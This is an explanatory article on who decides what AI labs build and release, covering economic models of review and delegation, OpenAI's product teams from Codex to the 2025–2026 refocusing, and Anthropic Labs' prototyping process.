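# Bottom-up decision-making in AI labs: who decides what to build and when to release it

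## What a release decision is and what an extra approval changes

In an AI company with bottom-up decision-making, engineers and researchers choose much of what the company builds, and the team behind a product can often release it without waiting for an executive's approval. Executives set the general direction and look closely at a few high-priority projects. Several leading AI companies work this way to some degree, and OpenAI has described its product teams as doing so. The practice is older than the AI industry. Most of the theory about it comes from economics, and most of the measurements come from ordinary software development.

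A release (or launch) makes a model, a product feature or a changed behaviour available to people outside the company. If only staff use a system, that is internal deployment, however long it lasts. In a delegated launch, the team that did the work can approve the release itself, within limits the company has set in advance. For example, the most capable models at the large companies typically go through a separate review under a frontier safety framework, which is the company's published rules for testing such models and deciding whether to release them.

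### Three decisions and four kinds of release

Choosing what to work on and choosing whether to release the result are separate decisions, so asking who "decides" at a company can get an answer about the wrong one. A company can give its researchers complete freedom over projects but make them wait for permission to launch, or it can assign a team its project and let the team decide when to release it. A badly chosen project wastes salaries and computing time, mostly the company's own, whereas a badly judged release reaches users.

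Withdrawing a release is a third decision, and companies make it on very different timetables. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Withdrawing GPT-4o took longer. OpenAI brought the model back after the troubled launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, then scheduled it for retirement in February 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). OpenAI retired it only from ChatGPT and kept it in the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

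What is released also varies, and the most conspicuous case is a new model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities but is open only to organisations Anthropic has verified. A company can also do a staged release, opening a model to a few users first and widening access later. OpenAI did a mild version of this with GPT-5, which went to individual and team accounts before enterprise and education ones.

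Some product features don't change the model. For example, OpenAI began letting phone users stay signed in to two accounts and switch between them in October 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

A lab can also update a model already in use, changing its behaviour but keeping its name in the menu. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise people in distress more reliably, and in May 2026 it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make its answers easier to read. Both count as the same kind of update, but their risks are very different.

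The easiest change is to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before every conversation, because rewriting it takes no retraining. OpenAI used a new system prompt in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Anthropic periodically revises the prompt for its Claude apps, but these revisions don't reach API customers, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. The same model can therefore behave differently for app users and API customers.

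Some changes reach users without anyone deciding to make them. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at two of its settings and accidentally shortened it at a third, which it restored on 4 February. The accidental change would not have gone through a launch process that starts when a team files a request.

### Who can stop a release

A sign-off is an approval that a release needs before it can go ahead. In an advisory review, the reviewer may object, but the decision-maker may overrule the objection. The consultancy Bain & Company uses this distinction in its scheme for assigning roles. People with an "input" role supply facts and judgments but have no veto. People with an "agree" role, such as executives responsible for legal compliance, must sign off before a proposal can move. One person makes the decision. Bain gives the example of a division of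 the chipmaker Intel, where several managers wanted a say in which products to develop. The division's head gave the decision to one planning manager and gave the product managers an input role. Some product managers kept second-guessing the planner until the head insisted on the new roles, and decisions got faster.

Both sorts of review involve a meeting and a document full of concerns, so an outsider can tell them apart only when the reviewer objects and the team wants to go ahead anyway. Central review, meaning review by executives or by a body outside the team, can be of either sort.

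Many companies also name a directly responsible individual, the one person who makes a project's decisions and answers for its result. The term started at Apple, according to *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*, a page in the public handbook of the software company GitLab. At GitLab, colleagues may give input, but the responsible individual does not have to explain decisions to them, because the company believes that people who must justify every choice will start running projects out of sight. GitLab admits in *Making Decisions*, another of its pages, that contributors can feel ignored as a result. Someone other than the responsible individual may make the final decision when an initiative involves three or more functions of the company or could do serious financial or reputational damage. The release of a widely used AI model would seem to meet those conditions easily.

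The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues that an AI agent should never hold the role, because machines, unlike humans, cannot take accountability for their actions.

Delegation also relies on strategic alignment (unrelated to aligning AI systems with human intentions), which means that staff share an understanding of the company's goals and priorities. If a team already knows what the executives would choose, asking them mostly delays the decision.

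### Two kinds of mistake

The case for delegating is that a team usually knows most about what it built, and that approval takes time. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, warns that the members of a central board may be too far from a change to understand its implications. The case against is that the team gets credit for a launch, while users, other teams and the public may bear much of the harm if it goes wrong.

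To work out how much a second opinion is worth, it helps to treat reviewers as filters that make errors, as Sah and Stiglitz (1985) did in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. Their evaluators judge projects imperfectly, so they sometimes reject a good one or accept a bad one, and the paper examines how these errors combine. In what it calls a hierarchy, a project must pass two evaluators in succession. In a polyarchy, either evaluator can accept it alone, so a project that one rejects gets another chance.

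If each evaluator accepts a project with probability $p$, the hierarchy accepts it with probability $p^2$ and the polyarchy with probability $2p - p^2$. The second probability is larger whenever $0 < p < 1$. A polyarchy therefore takes on more good projects and more bad ones, however anyone defines good and bad.

Now let a fraction $\alpha$ of projects be good, each earning $z_1$, and let the rest be bad, each costing $z_2$. Evaluators accept good projects with probability $p_1$ and bad ones with probability $p_2$. Per project, the polyarchy beats the hierarchy by

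$$2\left[\alpha z_1 p_1(1-p_1) - (1-\alpha) z_2 p_2(1-p_2)\right].$$

The formula $2p(1-p)$ is the probability that two evaluators disagree. Both systems accept a project that both evaluators like and reject one that both dislike. They differ only on projects with mixed reviews, which the polyarchy accepts and the hierarchy rejects.

A launch process with an extra sign-off is a hierarchy in this sense. A delegated launch has a single evaluator, so its approval probability, $p$, is halfway between those of the two systems, $p^2$ and $2p - p^2$.

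### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose teams propose 100 releases, 90 good and 10 bad. A team approves 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so if it needs no other approval, it ships 85.5 good releases and 2 bad ones. Now suppose a reviewer can block releases and is exactly as accurate as the team, with errors independent of the team's. The reviewer passes 95% of the 85.5 good releases and 20% of the 2 bad ones. The table shows this result, along with what happens if a second team may pick up whatever the first one rejects, or if there are two reviewers in a row.

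| Arrangement | Good releases shipped | Bad releases shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two teams may ship | 89.8 | 3.6 |
| One team alone | 85.5 | 2.0 |
| Team, then one reviewer | 81.2 | 0.4 |
| Team, then two reviewers | 77.2 | 0.08 |

The first reviewer stops 1.6 bad releases and blocks about 4.3 good ones, so the review is worth having if one bad release costs more than about 2.7 times what a good one earns. The formula from Sah and Stiglitz gives the same break-even ratio. If waiting for the reviewer also takes 2% off the value of each good release that still ships, the company loses the equivalent of another 1.6 good releases, and the break-even ratio rises to about 3.7.

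That is a low bar for a release that could seriously hurt someone. Plenty of product features will never come near it.

The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a bad release does enough damage to cancel out the benefit of ten good ones, but the company bears only a fifth of that damage because its users bear the rest. If the company counts only its own losses, it will skip the review, even though the review is worth doing when all the damage is counted. The same disagreement can arise inside the company, between a team that gets the credit for launching and the colleagues who would have to fix the resulting problems.

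A second reviewer is much harder to justify than the first. The second stops only another 0.32 bad releases and loses another 4.1 good ones, so the break-even ratio rises to about 12.7. A later paper by Sah and Stiglitz, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), chooses the number of evaluators by weighing the gains from more evaluation against its cost.

The share of proposals that are bad matters even more than the number of reviewers. If half of all proposals were bad, a single review would be worthwhile, ignoring delay, as soon as a bad release cost 0.3 times what a good one earns. If only one in a hundred were bad, a bad release would have to cost about 29 times what a good one earns. This is the best argument for sorting releases by risk before deciding who must approve them, and DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common pitfall.

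A high approval rate alone shows very little about whether reviewers are an effective check. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a study by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019, found that the firms' review boards had approved over 90% of the major changes they considered. Some boards had not rejected any all year. The FCA therefore doubted that the boards were much of a check, and it may have been right, particularly about the boards that rejected nothing. But the invented reviewer above, who is competent and independent, would approve about 93% of proposals, because the team has already removed most of the bad ones. Nearly three-quarters of that reviewer's rejections would also be wrong, which may explain some of the resentment that reviewers attract.

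The limited evidence on real approval boards is unfavorable. In survey research from 2019, DORA found no evidence that formal outside approval is associated with fewer failed changes. It found that such approval slows delivery and leads teams to group changes into larger, riskier batches. The FCA likewise found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failures, but also that firms with longer-established governance did better.

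These are correlations. DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to instability by adding approvals, so firms with heavy approval processes may include many that were already in trouble. In the FCA's data, major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, against 1.6% for all changes, despite getting more scrutiny, but they were also more complex to begin with. A failed software change is also usually noticed because it causes an outage, while a chatbot that has become slightly worse for some of its users may go unnoticed.

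### What the second check does to the first

A team probably judges its own work differently when it knows a reviewer will check it, although the argument so far has assumed that it doesn't. Sah and Stiglitz show that evaluators who know someone will recheck their decisions should set a lower bar than those who know nobody will. If evaluators adjust in this way, a hierarchy does not necessarily reject more of the bad projects.

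A lower bar is not necessarily bad. If the hypothetical team relaxes its standards and passes 98% of good releases and 40% of bad ones, the company ships 83.8 good and 0.8 bad releases after review. Compared with the strict team working alone, it gives up 1.7 good releases to stop 1.2 bad ones, which is a better trade than before. Carelessness makes the trade worse. If the team stops looking hard and lets through half of the bad releases while still passing 95% of the good ones, the company ships 81.2 good and 1 bad, and the break-even ratio rises from 2.7 to 4.3.

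*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) examines whether people keep investigating carefully. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who has the right to overrule a proposal will use it only if she knows enough to prefer something else. Otherwise, she does best to approve the proposal, because she might choose something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. An executive with many launches to approve is in this position, and so is one who hears that a launch has to go out tomorrow. In the model, both overload and urgency lead superiors to approve proposals after little or no investigation.

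So a sign-off that exists on paper may check nothing, and it may also do some harm. In the model, a subordinate works to find out which projects are good, and the superior can do the same. She becomes informed with probability $E$. If she keeps the right to decide, the subordinate's reward for learning more is proportional to $1 - E$, because an informed superior will pick her own favourite. If she delegates, the reward is proportional to $1 - \beta E$, where $\beta$ is the share of his benefit that the subordinate still gets when her favourite goes ahead. With $E$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.5 (invented figures again), those values are 0.4 if she keeps the right and 0.7 if she delegates. Delegation gets more initiative out of the subordinate, but the superior loses some control.

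This theory is more about choosing what to work on than about whether to release it, so it isn't a general case against review. Aghion and Tirole point out that more checking makes people behave better when everyone knows in advance what a wrong action looks like, as with embezzlement. A launch review usually mixes this kind of checking, such as confirming that a team ran a required safety test, with second-guessing whether the product was a good idea. The second-guessing might dampen the team's initiative, but the safety check should not.

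In the model, a superior loses less by delegating when the subordinate's preferred choice tends to be good for her too, which is roughly what companies hope to get from strategic alignment. She should keep decisions that affect other divisions or the image of the whole firm, and a prominent AI release can affect both.

When a subordinate and a superior want sufficiently different things, a subordinate who can be overruled does better to keep quiet, because anything he tells the superior makes her more likely to overrule him. GitLab has the same worry about projects going out of sight. This suggests that a central reviewer with a veto may hear less from the team than an adviser would, and least in the cases where the veto matters most.

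### Reviewers who see what the team saw

The example assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the team's, which seems to be the assumption most likely to fail. The bad releases that reach the reviewer are the ones that looked fine to the team, and they will probably look fine to a reviewer who reads the team's own test results.

Suppose such a reviewer passes 80% of the bad releases that the team missed, instead of 20%, and still rejects 5% of the good ones. The review then stops 0.4 bad releases instead of 1.6, and loses just as many good ones. The break-even ratio rises from 2.7 to about 10.7, before accounting for delay. If the reviewer always agrees with the team, the review changes only the launch date.

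Anthropic had a version of this problem in April 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. On 16 April it added instructions to the system prompt that capped the length of the model's responses. InfoQ (2026) reported that weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of a regression. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests while investigating complaints, found a 3% drop in quality, and removed the instructions on 20 April. A second approver would have had no grounds to object without the results of the broader tests.

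A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch shares the team's incentive to be optimistic as well as its data. Moving the reviewer to another department does not help much if the incentive and the data stay the same.

### Releases that the company can undo

The harm from a bad release depends heavily on how long it stays out. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, made the best-known statement of this point in his 2016 letter to shareholders, which called consequential and nearly irreversible decisions "one-way doors", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016). He warned against using one process for everything, and in the following year's letter, which Amazon has published, he recommended a lightweight process for reversible decisions, or "two-way doors". In the company's letter for 2024, Amazon's current chief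 executive repeated the advice and added that two-way doors are the vast majority and that staff can decide on them quickly and locally.

In the invented example, suppose that each week a bad release stays out does damage equal to the value of one good release. If the company withdraws it after a week, the damage is 1, far below the break-even ratio of 3.7, and reviewing everything beforehand loses more than it saves. If the release stays out for ten weeks, the damage is 10, and the review saves 16 and loses 5.9. The savings and losses are equal when a bad release stays out for a little under four weeks.

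Good monitoring can therefore partly replace prior review. Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate goes ahead without approval, and the superior may look at the result later and stop the work. Since stopping work already under way is expensive, she will do so only when the loss from letting it continue is large. This arrangement falls between full delegation and prior approval in both how much initiative it encourages and how much control the superior gives up.

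A rollback works only if someone notices the problem. OpenAI's monitoring caught the o4-mini fault within days, but Anthropic took longer with Claude Code. Anthropic says it began investigating complaints in early March 2026, and at first could not tell them from normal variation in user feedback or reproduce the faults in its own tests. Three separate changes turned out to be responsible. Each was simple to reverse once found, but the company was still undoing them on 20 April. A rollback also does not repair whatever happened to users in the meantime.

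Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is the clearest example in the industry of a release that can't be undone. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for others to run on their own machines. OpenAI can retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT whenever it chooses, but it can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A review of whether to publish weights can therefore only help if it happens before the release.

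## OpenAI's product teams from 2024 to 2026

Much of what outsiders know about how OpenAI's product teams launch products comes from Kevin Weil's interview on Lenny's Podcast, *OpenAI's CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* (2025). Weil was then OpenAI's chief product officer, overseeing ChatGPT, the business products and the API, and had earlier run product at Instagram and Twitter. The host asked how the company released good products so quickly, and whether Weil or Sam Altman, the chief executive, reviewed everything before it went out.

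### What Weil said about reviews

According to the machine-made transcript on Metacast, Weil said that OpenAI does hold product reviews on key projects. It has no regular ritual for them, because he would never want a launch to stall "waiting for a review with me or Sam". If he is travelling or Altman is busy, he said, "that's a bad reason for us not to ship". On the biggest and highest-priority work "we have a pretty close beat on it", he said, but he added that they try not to, because they want teams to move quickly.

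Weil was objecting to one particular cause of delay, an executive's full calendar. He did not say that launches go unreviewed, or that an executive who had seen a product and disliked it would let it go out anyway. *Kevin Weil on OpenAI and the Future of AI Products*, an unofficial summary of the episode, has "no launch reviews blocking shipping", which goes further than he did. What he described is close to the contingent delegation in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the subordinate goes ahead and the superior may step in later. He didn't explain who approves a launch when he and Altman are both away. (The most capable models are a separate matter, since OpenAI's Preparedness team tests them before release.)

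Weil said OpenAI set a rough strategy each year and a roadmap each quarter. He was sure the roadmap would not match what the company shipped three months later, and he expected to discard it about halfway through the quarter, once people had learned something new. He still thought planning was worthwhile because it made everyone stop and ask what had worked. It also exposed dependencies, such as a product that needed something from the infrastructure team first. People had to agree on the direction, but Weil wanted the engineers, designers and researchers building a product to decide what it should be within that direction.

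His main reason was that the technology kept changing. He said that about every two months computers could do something they had never done before, and that the people building with the models had the best sense of what those models could do. This is the usual argument for delegating to whoever knows most, with the added point that the knowledge can go out of date before it is used in a quarterly plan.

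OpenAI also kept the number of product managers low, at about 25 according to the unofficial summary. Weil, a product manager himself, thought that having too many fills a company with slide decks and ideas instead of finished work. A manager with slightly too many engineers has no time to micromanage, so the engineers make more of the decisions. He still expected product managers to step in when a decision was stuck and nobody else would make it. He said junior product managers sometimes struggled because they needed someone to assign them an area and a task, and nobody had time to.

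Weil accepted that OpenAI would make some mistakes by moving fast. He said Altman pushed hard for speed and understood that some launches would not work and that OpenAI would have to roll them back. Weil's own example was a minor mistake, the company's confusing model names. Later that month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for much more serious reasons. Weil said there are some errors "you just don't want to make" and that teams sometimes build extra software around a model to prevent them, but he gave no rule for identifying those errors.

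Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, described a similar attitude four months later in *Inside ChatGPT*, another episode of Lenny's Podcast. He was on the hackathon team that shipped the original ChatGPT ten days after the decision to release it. One of the company's working principles is the question "Is it maximally accelerated?", and a team that is asked this often has to justify waiting but not launching.

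### How a project starts

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had co-founded the software company Segment, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to the summer of 2025 and gave a team member's view of the same system in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), on his site calv.info. When he arrived and asked about the roadmap for the next quarter, he was told "this doesn't exist". By the time he left there was one, which fits Weil's description of quarterly planning. During his time there, OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000. By July 2026 it had roughly 4,500, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart, *OpenAI*.

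Work usually started when a few people built something without asking permission. If it looked promising, others joined and a team formed. Researchers had the most freedom, and the head of the Codex project used to tell French-Owen to think of each of them as a "mini-executive". The drawback was that someone had to get a researcher interested in a problem first, and one that seemed boring or already solved probably got no attention. Routine maintenance and repeated testing would presumably suffer most, although French-Owen doesn't say so.

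Sulman Choudhry, the head of engineering for ChatGPT, gave much the same account in an interview with Gregor Ojstersek (2026), *Inside OpenAI's Engineering Culture*. Choudhry estimated that about 80% of ideas come from below. Leaders supply a few metrics for progress towards the company's mission, and people propose projects by building a prototype and sharing a demo or a short video. An idea first develops inside an existing team and gets its own team only if it shows strong potential.

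OpenAI decides whether to keep investing in a product by asking whether enough people use it, whether they benefit from it, and whether it fits the long-term strategy. It can stop investing in a popular product that doesn't fit, or continue with an unpopular one because the idea still looks promising. Strategy therefore comes in after the prototype, when leaders have a good deal of say.

The 80% figure is one manager's estimate of the share of ideas that come from below, and it doesn't measure staff or computing time. A company could get four-fifths of its ideas this way and still spend most of its computing power on the other fifth.

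Each project has a single directly responsible individual. Choudhry contrasted this with companies that name separate ones for design, product and engineering. This settles who decides within a project, but several projects can still pursue the same goal, and OpenAI seems not to mind. French-Owen counted three or four rival prototypes before Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and Choudhry remembered three to five teams, some of them outside the ChatGPT organisation.

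Having several teams build competing prototypes can be worth the duplicated effort. Suppose each prototype has an independent 40% chance (an invented figure) of turning into something worth launching. A single team then fails 60% of the time, while four teams all fail about 13% of the time and five about 8%. The real gain from adding teams is smaller, because they use the same models and will tend to fail for the same reasons. Still, each attempt takes only a few people's time for a while, and the company can stop the losing ones before any user depends on them.

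### Codex, from company goal to launch

Codex is a coding agent that takes a programming task from a user, works on it in its own environment for several minutes, and proposes a change to the code. OpenAI launched it in May 2025, and French-Owen was on the team.

In the first step French-Owen records, OpenAI's leaders set a goal in November 2024 of launching a coding agent in 2025. By February 2025 the company had several internal tools that used its models well. Many programmers outside the company were adopting AI coding tools, and people at OpenAI felt pressure to have their own product. French-Owen returned early from paternity leave to help. A week later the company merged two teams, in a process he calls "slightly chaotic", and the merged team began a sprint.

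The team had about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people working on sales and marketing, and one product manager. When it needed engineers who knew ChatGPT, it asked the managers there, and two engineers started the next day without waiting for a planning cycle. The team built the isolated environment in which the agent runs code, made users' code download faster, and trained a custom version of a model to edit programs. It also had to forecast how much computing capacity the launch would need.

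The night before the launch, five of them stayed until four in the morning deploying OpenAI's main backend program, which took hours. They were back for the announcement and livestream at eight, then switched the product on. It appeared in ChatGPT's sidebar, and French-Owen had never seen a product gain users so quickly just from being there. Over the next 53 days, Codex generated 630,000 public pull requests (proposed changes to a software project).

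Codex went from its first lines of code to release in seven weeks. That is very fast, but it leaves out the prototypes and the work of the infrastructure and model-training teams that Codex relied on, as French-Owen acknowledges in a footnote. About six months passed between the company goal and the launch.

Rank-and-file staff built the prototypes, and the Codex team decided what form the product would take. They chose to let the agent work alone and report back, while some competing tools kept the programmer involved at every step. French-Owen calls this a gamble, because the models of the time could work for minutes but not for hours. Managers lent the extra engineers and probably also decided to merge the teams, since Choudhry described the company bringing them together once it saw a big opportunity. It isn't clear whether the November goal prompted the prototypes or the prototypes prompted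 the goal.

Neither account records who gave the final approval. Codex launched with a livestream and a place in ChatGPT's sidebar, which suggests that many people outside the team had agreed to the launch. Weil said executives watched high-priority work closely, and a product that met a company-wide goal would have been part of that work. Codex is therefore good evidence that OpenAI lets staff invent things without permission, but weak evidence that teams launch important products without approval.

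French-Owen also found executives "quite visible and heavily involved", with Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and others regularly joining in on Slack, the chat service OpenAI uses for nearly all its internal communication. This makes a formal review less necessary, because an executive who has followed a project for weeks can object long before launch. It also makes it less clear how much teams decide for themselves, because a remark from the chief executive in a team's channel may work much like an instruction, even if Altman doesn't mean it as one.

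### What the speed cost

At OpenAI, the team that planned to do the work decided how the software should fit together, with no central committee involved. French-Owen says this led to both speed and duplication. He saw about half a dozen separate libraries for jobs such as managing queues of tasks or running agents in a loop. Each presumably made sense for the team that wrote it, but engineers on other teams then had to understand several ways of doing the same thing.

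The main backend had become something of a dumping ground. The automated checks on the shared code broke more often than French-Owen would have expected, and even a partial run of the tests could take about half an hour. He attributes these problems to fast hiring and a lack of tools, so delegation only partly explains them, and he adds that internal teams were putting a lot of work into fixing them. The problems matter for delegated launches because when a team approves its own release, automated tests have to catch much of what a reviewer might have caught, and people learn to ignore tests that often break for no good reason.

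The Codex team worked until eleven or midnight most nights, and worked most weekends too. French-Owen, whose newborn was waking at half past five, says he had hardly worked as hard in a decade, but he calls the launch one of the highlights of his career. He thinks a less senior group would have failed.

All of these people liked the system. Weil and Choudhry were speaking for the company, partly to people it might want to hire, and French-Owen was writing about a launch that had gone well. French-Owen warns that teams at OpenAI differ a great deal. An engineer whose prototype lost out to Codex might have described the system differently.

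### How leaders narrowed the range of products

On Monday 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo telling them to put ChatGPT first. Associated Press (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable and better at adapting to individual users. To make room, OpenAI would delay its work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. Bloomberg's own sources said the memo called for a "surge" on ChatGPT (*OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). Gizmodo reported that the plan included temporary transfers between teams, and that OpenAI had unveiled some of the delayed features only a few months earlier.

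OpenAI uses an internal scale of urgency that runs from yellow to red, and it had already declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality before the "code red", according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'*.

About ten days later Fidji Simo, who had joined that summer to run OpenAI's applications, published *Joining OpenAI at 10*, an essay for the company's tenth birthday. One of its headings is "Direction comes from the bottom up". Simo wrote that OpenAI had no typical product roadmap cycle and that researchers could pursue ideas that might change the company's course. One of her examples of the results was a shopping agent, though Altman had just delayed work on shopping agents. The essay and the memo can both be accurate, because Simo was writing mainly about how researchers find new ideas, while Altman was deciding which products would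 get people and computing time that winter.

The cuts broadened in March 2026. Simo told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI must not be "distracted by side quests" and had to get productivity right, especially for businesses. Altman and Mark Chen, the head of research, were working out which areas to scale back, and staff would learn the outcome in the following weeks. OpenAI declined to comment on the plans, according to Arámburo's 2026 Reuters article, *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*.

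Current and former employees told the Journal that OpenAI had lost focus because of the number of projects it was running in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026). OpenAI often moved computing power between teams at short notice. The team behind Sora, a video generator, reported to the research department even though Sora was one of the company's most prominent products. An agent mode that could use a web browser had reportedly lost most of its users because nobody knew what it was for.

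Sora was the largest product OpenAI cut. Its app came out in September 2025, briefly reached first place in Apple's App Store, and then stopped growing. In mid-March 2026 OpenAI planned to move video generation into ChatGPT, but by April it had shut Sora down. Brockman defended the decision in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, saying that the company's text models were the right technology to bet on. The closure also ended a planned $1 billion investment by Disney, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*.

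OpenAI planned to combine Atlas, the web browser it released in October 2025, with ChatGPT and Codex in a single desktop "superapp". In May 2026 that app still had no launch date. OpenAI had also halted OpenAI for Science, its effort to apply its models to research. Weil, who had moved from product to become vice president of science, left the company.

Brockman took control of product in steps. He was already leading the superapp project in March. When Simo went on medical leave in early April, he took over the product organisation, as Axios reported in *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). In May the arrangement became permanent, and Brockman merged the ChatGPT, Codex and API teams into one. Thibault Sottiaux, the engineer who had built up Codex, took charge of the core product and platform, and Turley moved from ChatGPT to business products. Simo left in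 July, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026), and Brockman kept the ChatGPT business.

By August, Brockman was meeting more customers and teams than ever, and a source described him as "a founder in founder mode", according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Altman remained chief executive, but Brockman had become the boss in day-to-day operations, according to The Verge (quoted in Parekh, 2026). In November, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reported that Brockman had personally told the chief revenue officer in August that her time at the company was ending.

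### Whether bottom-up choice was to blame

OpenAI had clearly taken on more than it could support. Simo told staff in a memo that spreading across too many apps had slowed the company down. Altman conceded missteps to TIME, including in product direction, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). It is less clear that letting teams choose their own work caused the trouble.

The best evidence that bottom-up decision-making caused problems at OpenAI concerns computing power. When a team starts a project, other teams lose the computing time it uses. French-Owen says the processors for a single niche feature of Codex cost as much as the entire infrastructure of Segment, his former company. In the spring of 2026 Brockman said that OpenAI's computing power was "not enough for even a personal assistant and the Codex line". If OpenAI lacks the computing power for two products, a culture that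 lets anybody start a third is going to cause problems.

But executives had chosen much of the product range themselves. Altman compared the launches of 2025 to "betting on a series of startups", which suggests a deliberate strategy. The hardware device made with the designer Jony Ive and the advertising business are unlikely to have begun as engineers' demos. Leaders presumably also made the decisions to move computing power between teams at short notice. Teams may have had too many ideas, but executives kept approving them as products.

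The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) took a more charitable view in his newsletter issue *22 March 2026*, describing the projects as experiments by a company looking for something more durable than a model that rivals can match. Most such experiments fail, so a long list of abandoned products would not show that anyone had chosen badly. He also pointed out that refocusing does not solve the original problem, because nobody yet knows what the right product looks like or what OpenAI's lasting advantage could be.

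Simo instead attributed the cuts to Codex's success. She wrote in March that companies go through phases of exploring and refocusing, and that they should double down on a new bet when it starts to work, as Codex had. If she is right, leaders were rewarding bottom-up work, since Codex had grown out of prototypes that nobody needed permission to build. The reorganisation in May supports her explanation, because it put the engineer most associated with Codex in charge of the core product.

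Her explanation fits December less well. Altman's memo was about ChatGPT and came a few weeks after Google released Gemini 3. By March OpenAI was worried about Anthropic, whose success with programmers and businesses Simo called a "wake-up call". OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and one platform is easier to explain to investors than a collection of apps. Outside pressure seems to explain the timing better than anything that happened inside the product teams.

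Some products that began with researchers or small teams did well out of the changes, and others did badly.

| Product | How it began | What leaders did with it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A hackathon team's project | Put it ahead of other work in December 2025 |
| Codex | Several teams' prototypes, alongside a company goal | Merged it with ChatGPT and promoted its head |
| Sora | Research on how the physical world behaves | Shut it down in spring 2026 |
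| Shopping agent | Research on models that carry out long tasks | Delayed further work in December 2025 |

Starting among the staff neither protected a product nor counted against it. Codex and Sora differ more in when OpenAI made its choice. It picked one direction for Codex while the alternatives were still prototypes, so a few people lost some weeks of work when it dropped the others. It made its decision about Sora after millions had downloaded the app and Disney had agreed to invest. OpenAI did have too many products at once, but the expensive mistake was probably launching so many of them at full scale, which its leaders could have chosen not to do.

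### Who approves a launch now

OpenAI does not appear to have published how it approves ordinary product launches under Brockman. In the most recent first-hand account, from March 2026, Choudhry says the directly responsible individual has decision-making authority over the whole project. That account dates from shortly before Brockman took over, and the authority it describes may not include the final decision on release.

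A team's own wishes are sometimes not enough to get a feature released. In the spring, OpenAI shelved a planned adult mode for ChatGPT after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web. Their objections stopped the feature, although it isn't known whether any of them had a formal right to block it.

In her essay, Simo wrote that safety at other companies is the last thing anyone checks before launch, and that a separate team often does the checking, whereas at OpenAI safety is everyone's job. A good argument for this is that a team that thinks about safety from the start can change the design, while a reviewer who arrives in the final week can do little except delay the launch. But a team that checks its own work will tend to miss the same things twice, and sharing responsibility doesn't fix that unless someone with different information also checks. OpenAI has central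 safety staff who could do this, in what Simo calls its Safety Systems team. Axios reported that the team's head, Johannes Heidecke, left in the summer of 2026, as did the company's head of ethics.

Small features probably still go out much as they did under Weil, since no president could look at all of them. The larger change may be that executives watch more of the work. Weil made an exception for the biggest and highest-priority projects, and in April 2025 many products fell outside it. Now that ChatGPT, Codex and the API belong to one organisation building one platform, the exception could cover most of what OpenAI releases.

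## Anthropic Labs and the making of Claude Code

OpenAI shut Sora down only after millions of people had downloaded it. At Anthropic, a small team called Labs tries to stop unpromising products much earlier, and expects most of its projects to fail. Labs made the first version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The team that now runs Claude Code lets some changes into its software without any person's approval.

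### How Labs picks its projects

Labs started in mid-2024 with two members, according to Field of The Verge. It had about 20 by September 2026, when its head, Ben Mann, described it to Business Insider. Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, recalled that a few years earlier he had to persuade the company to release products at all.

Members of Labs build prototypes of new products, which they call "bets". About every two weeks the team holds a "persevere or pivot" review, according to *70%项目注定被砍*, 李's Chinese summary of the Business Insider article. If a bet is doing badly, the team ends it or merges it into another, and the people on it start something else. Mann puts the success rate at 20 to 30%. A successful bet leaves Labs and gets its own team, usually once more than four people are working on it, according to another summary, 机器之心's *Anthropic Labs揭秘* (2026). Some unsuccessful bets still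 prove useful, and a few ended up in products such as Claude's Chrome extension.

Labs can tolerate failing three times out of four because its bets are small. Suppose each failed bet takes three people six weeks (invented figures). The three failures for each success would then take 54 weeks of one person's time, or about a year. Computing time could add a lot to that. The same failure rate would be ruinous for products as large as Sora.

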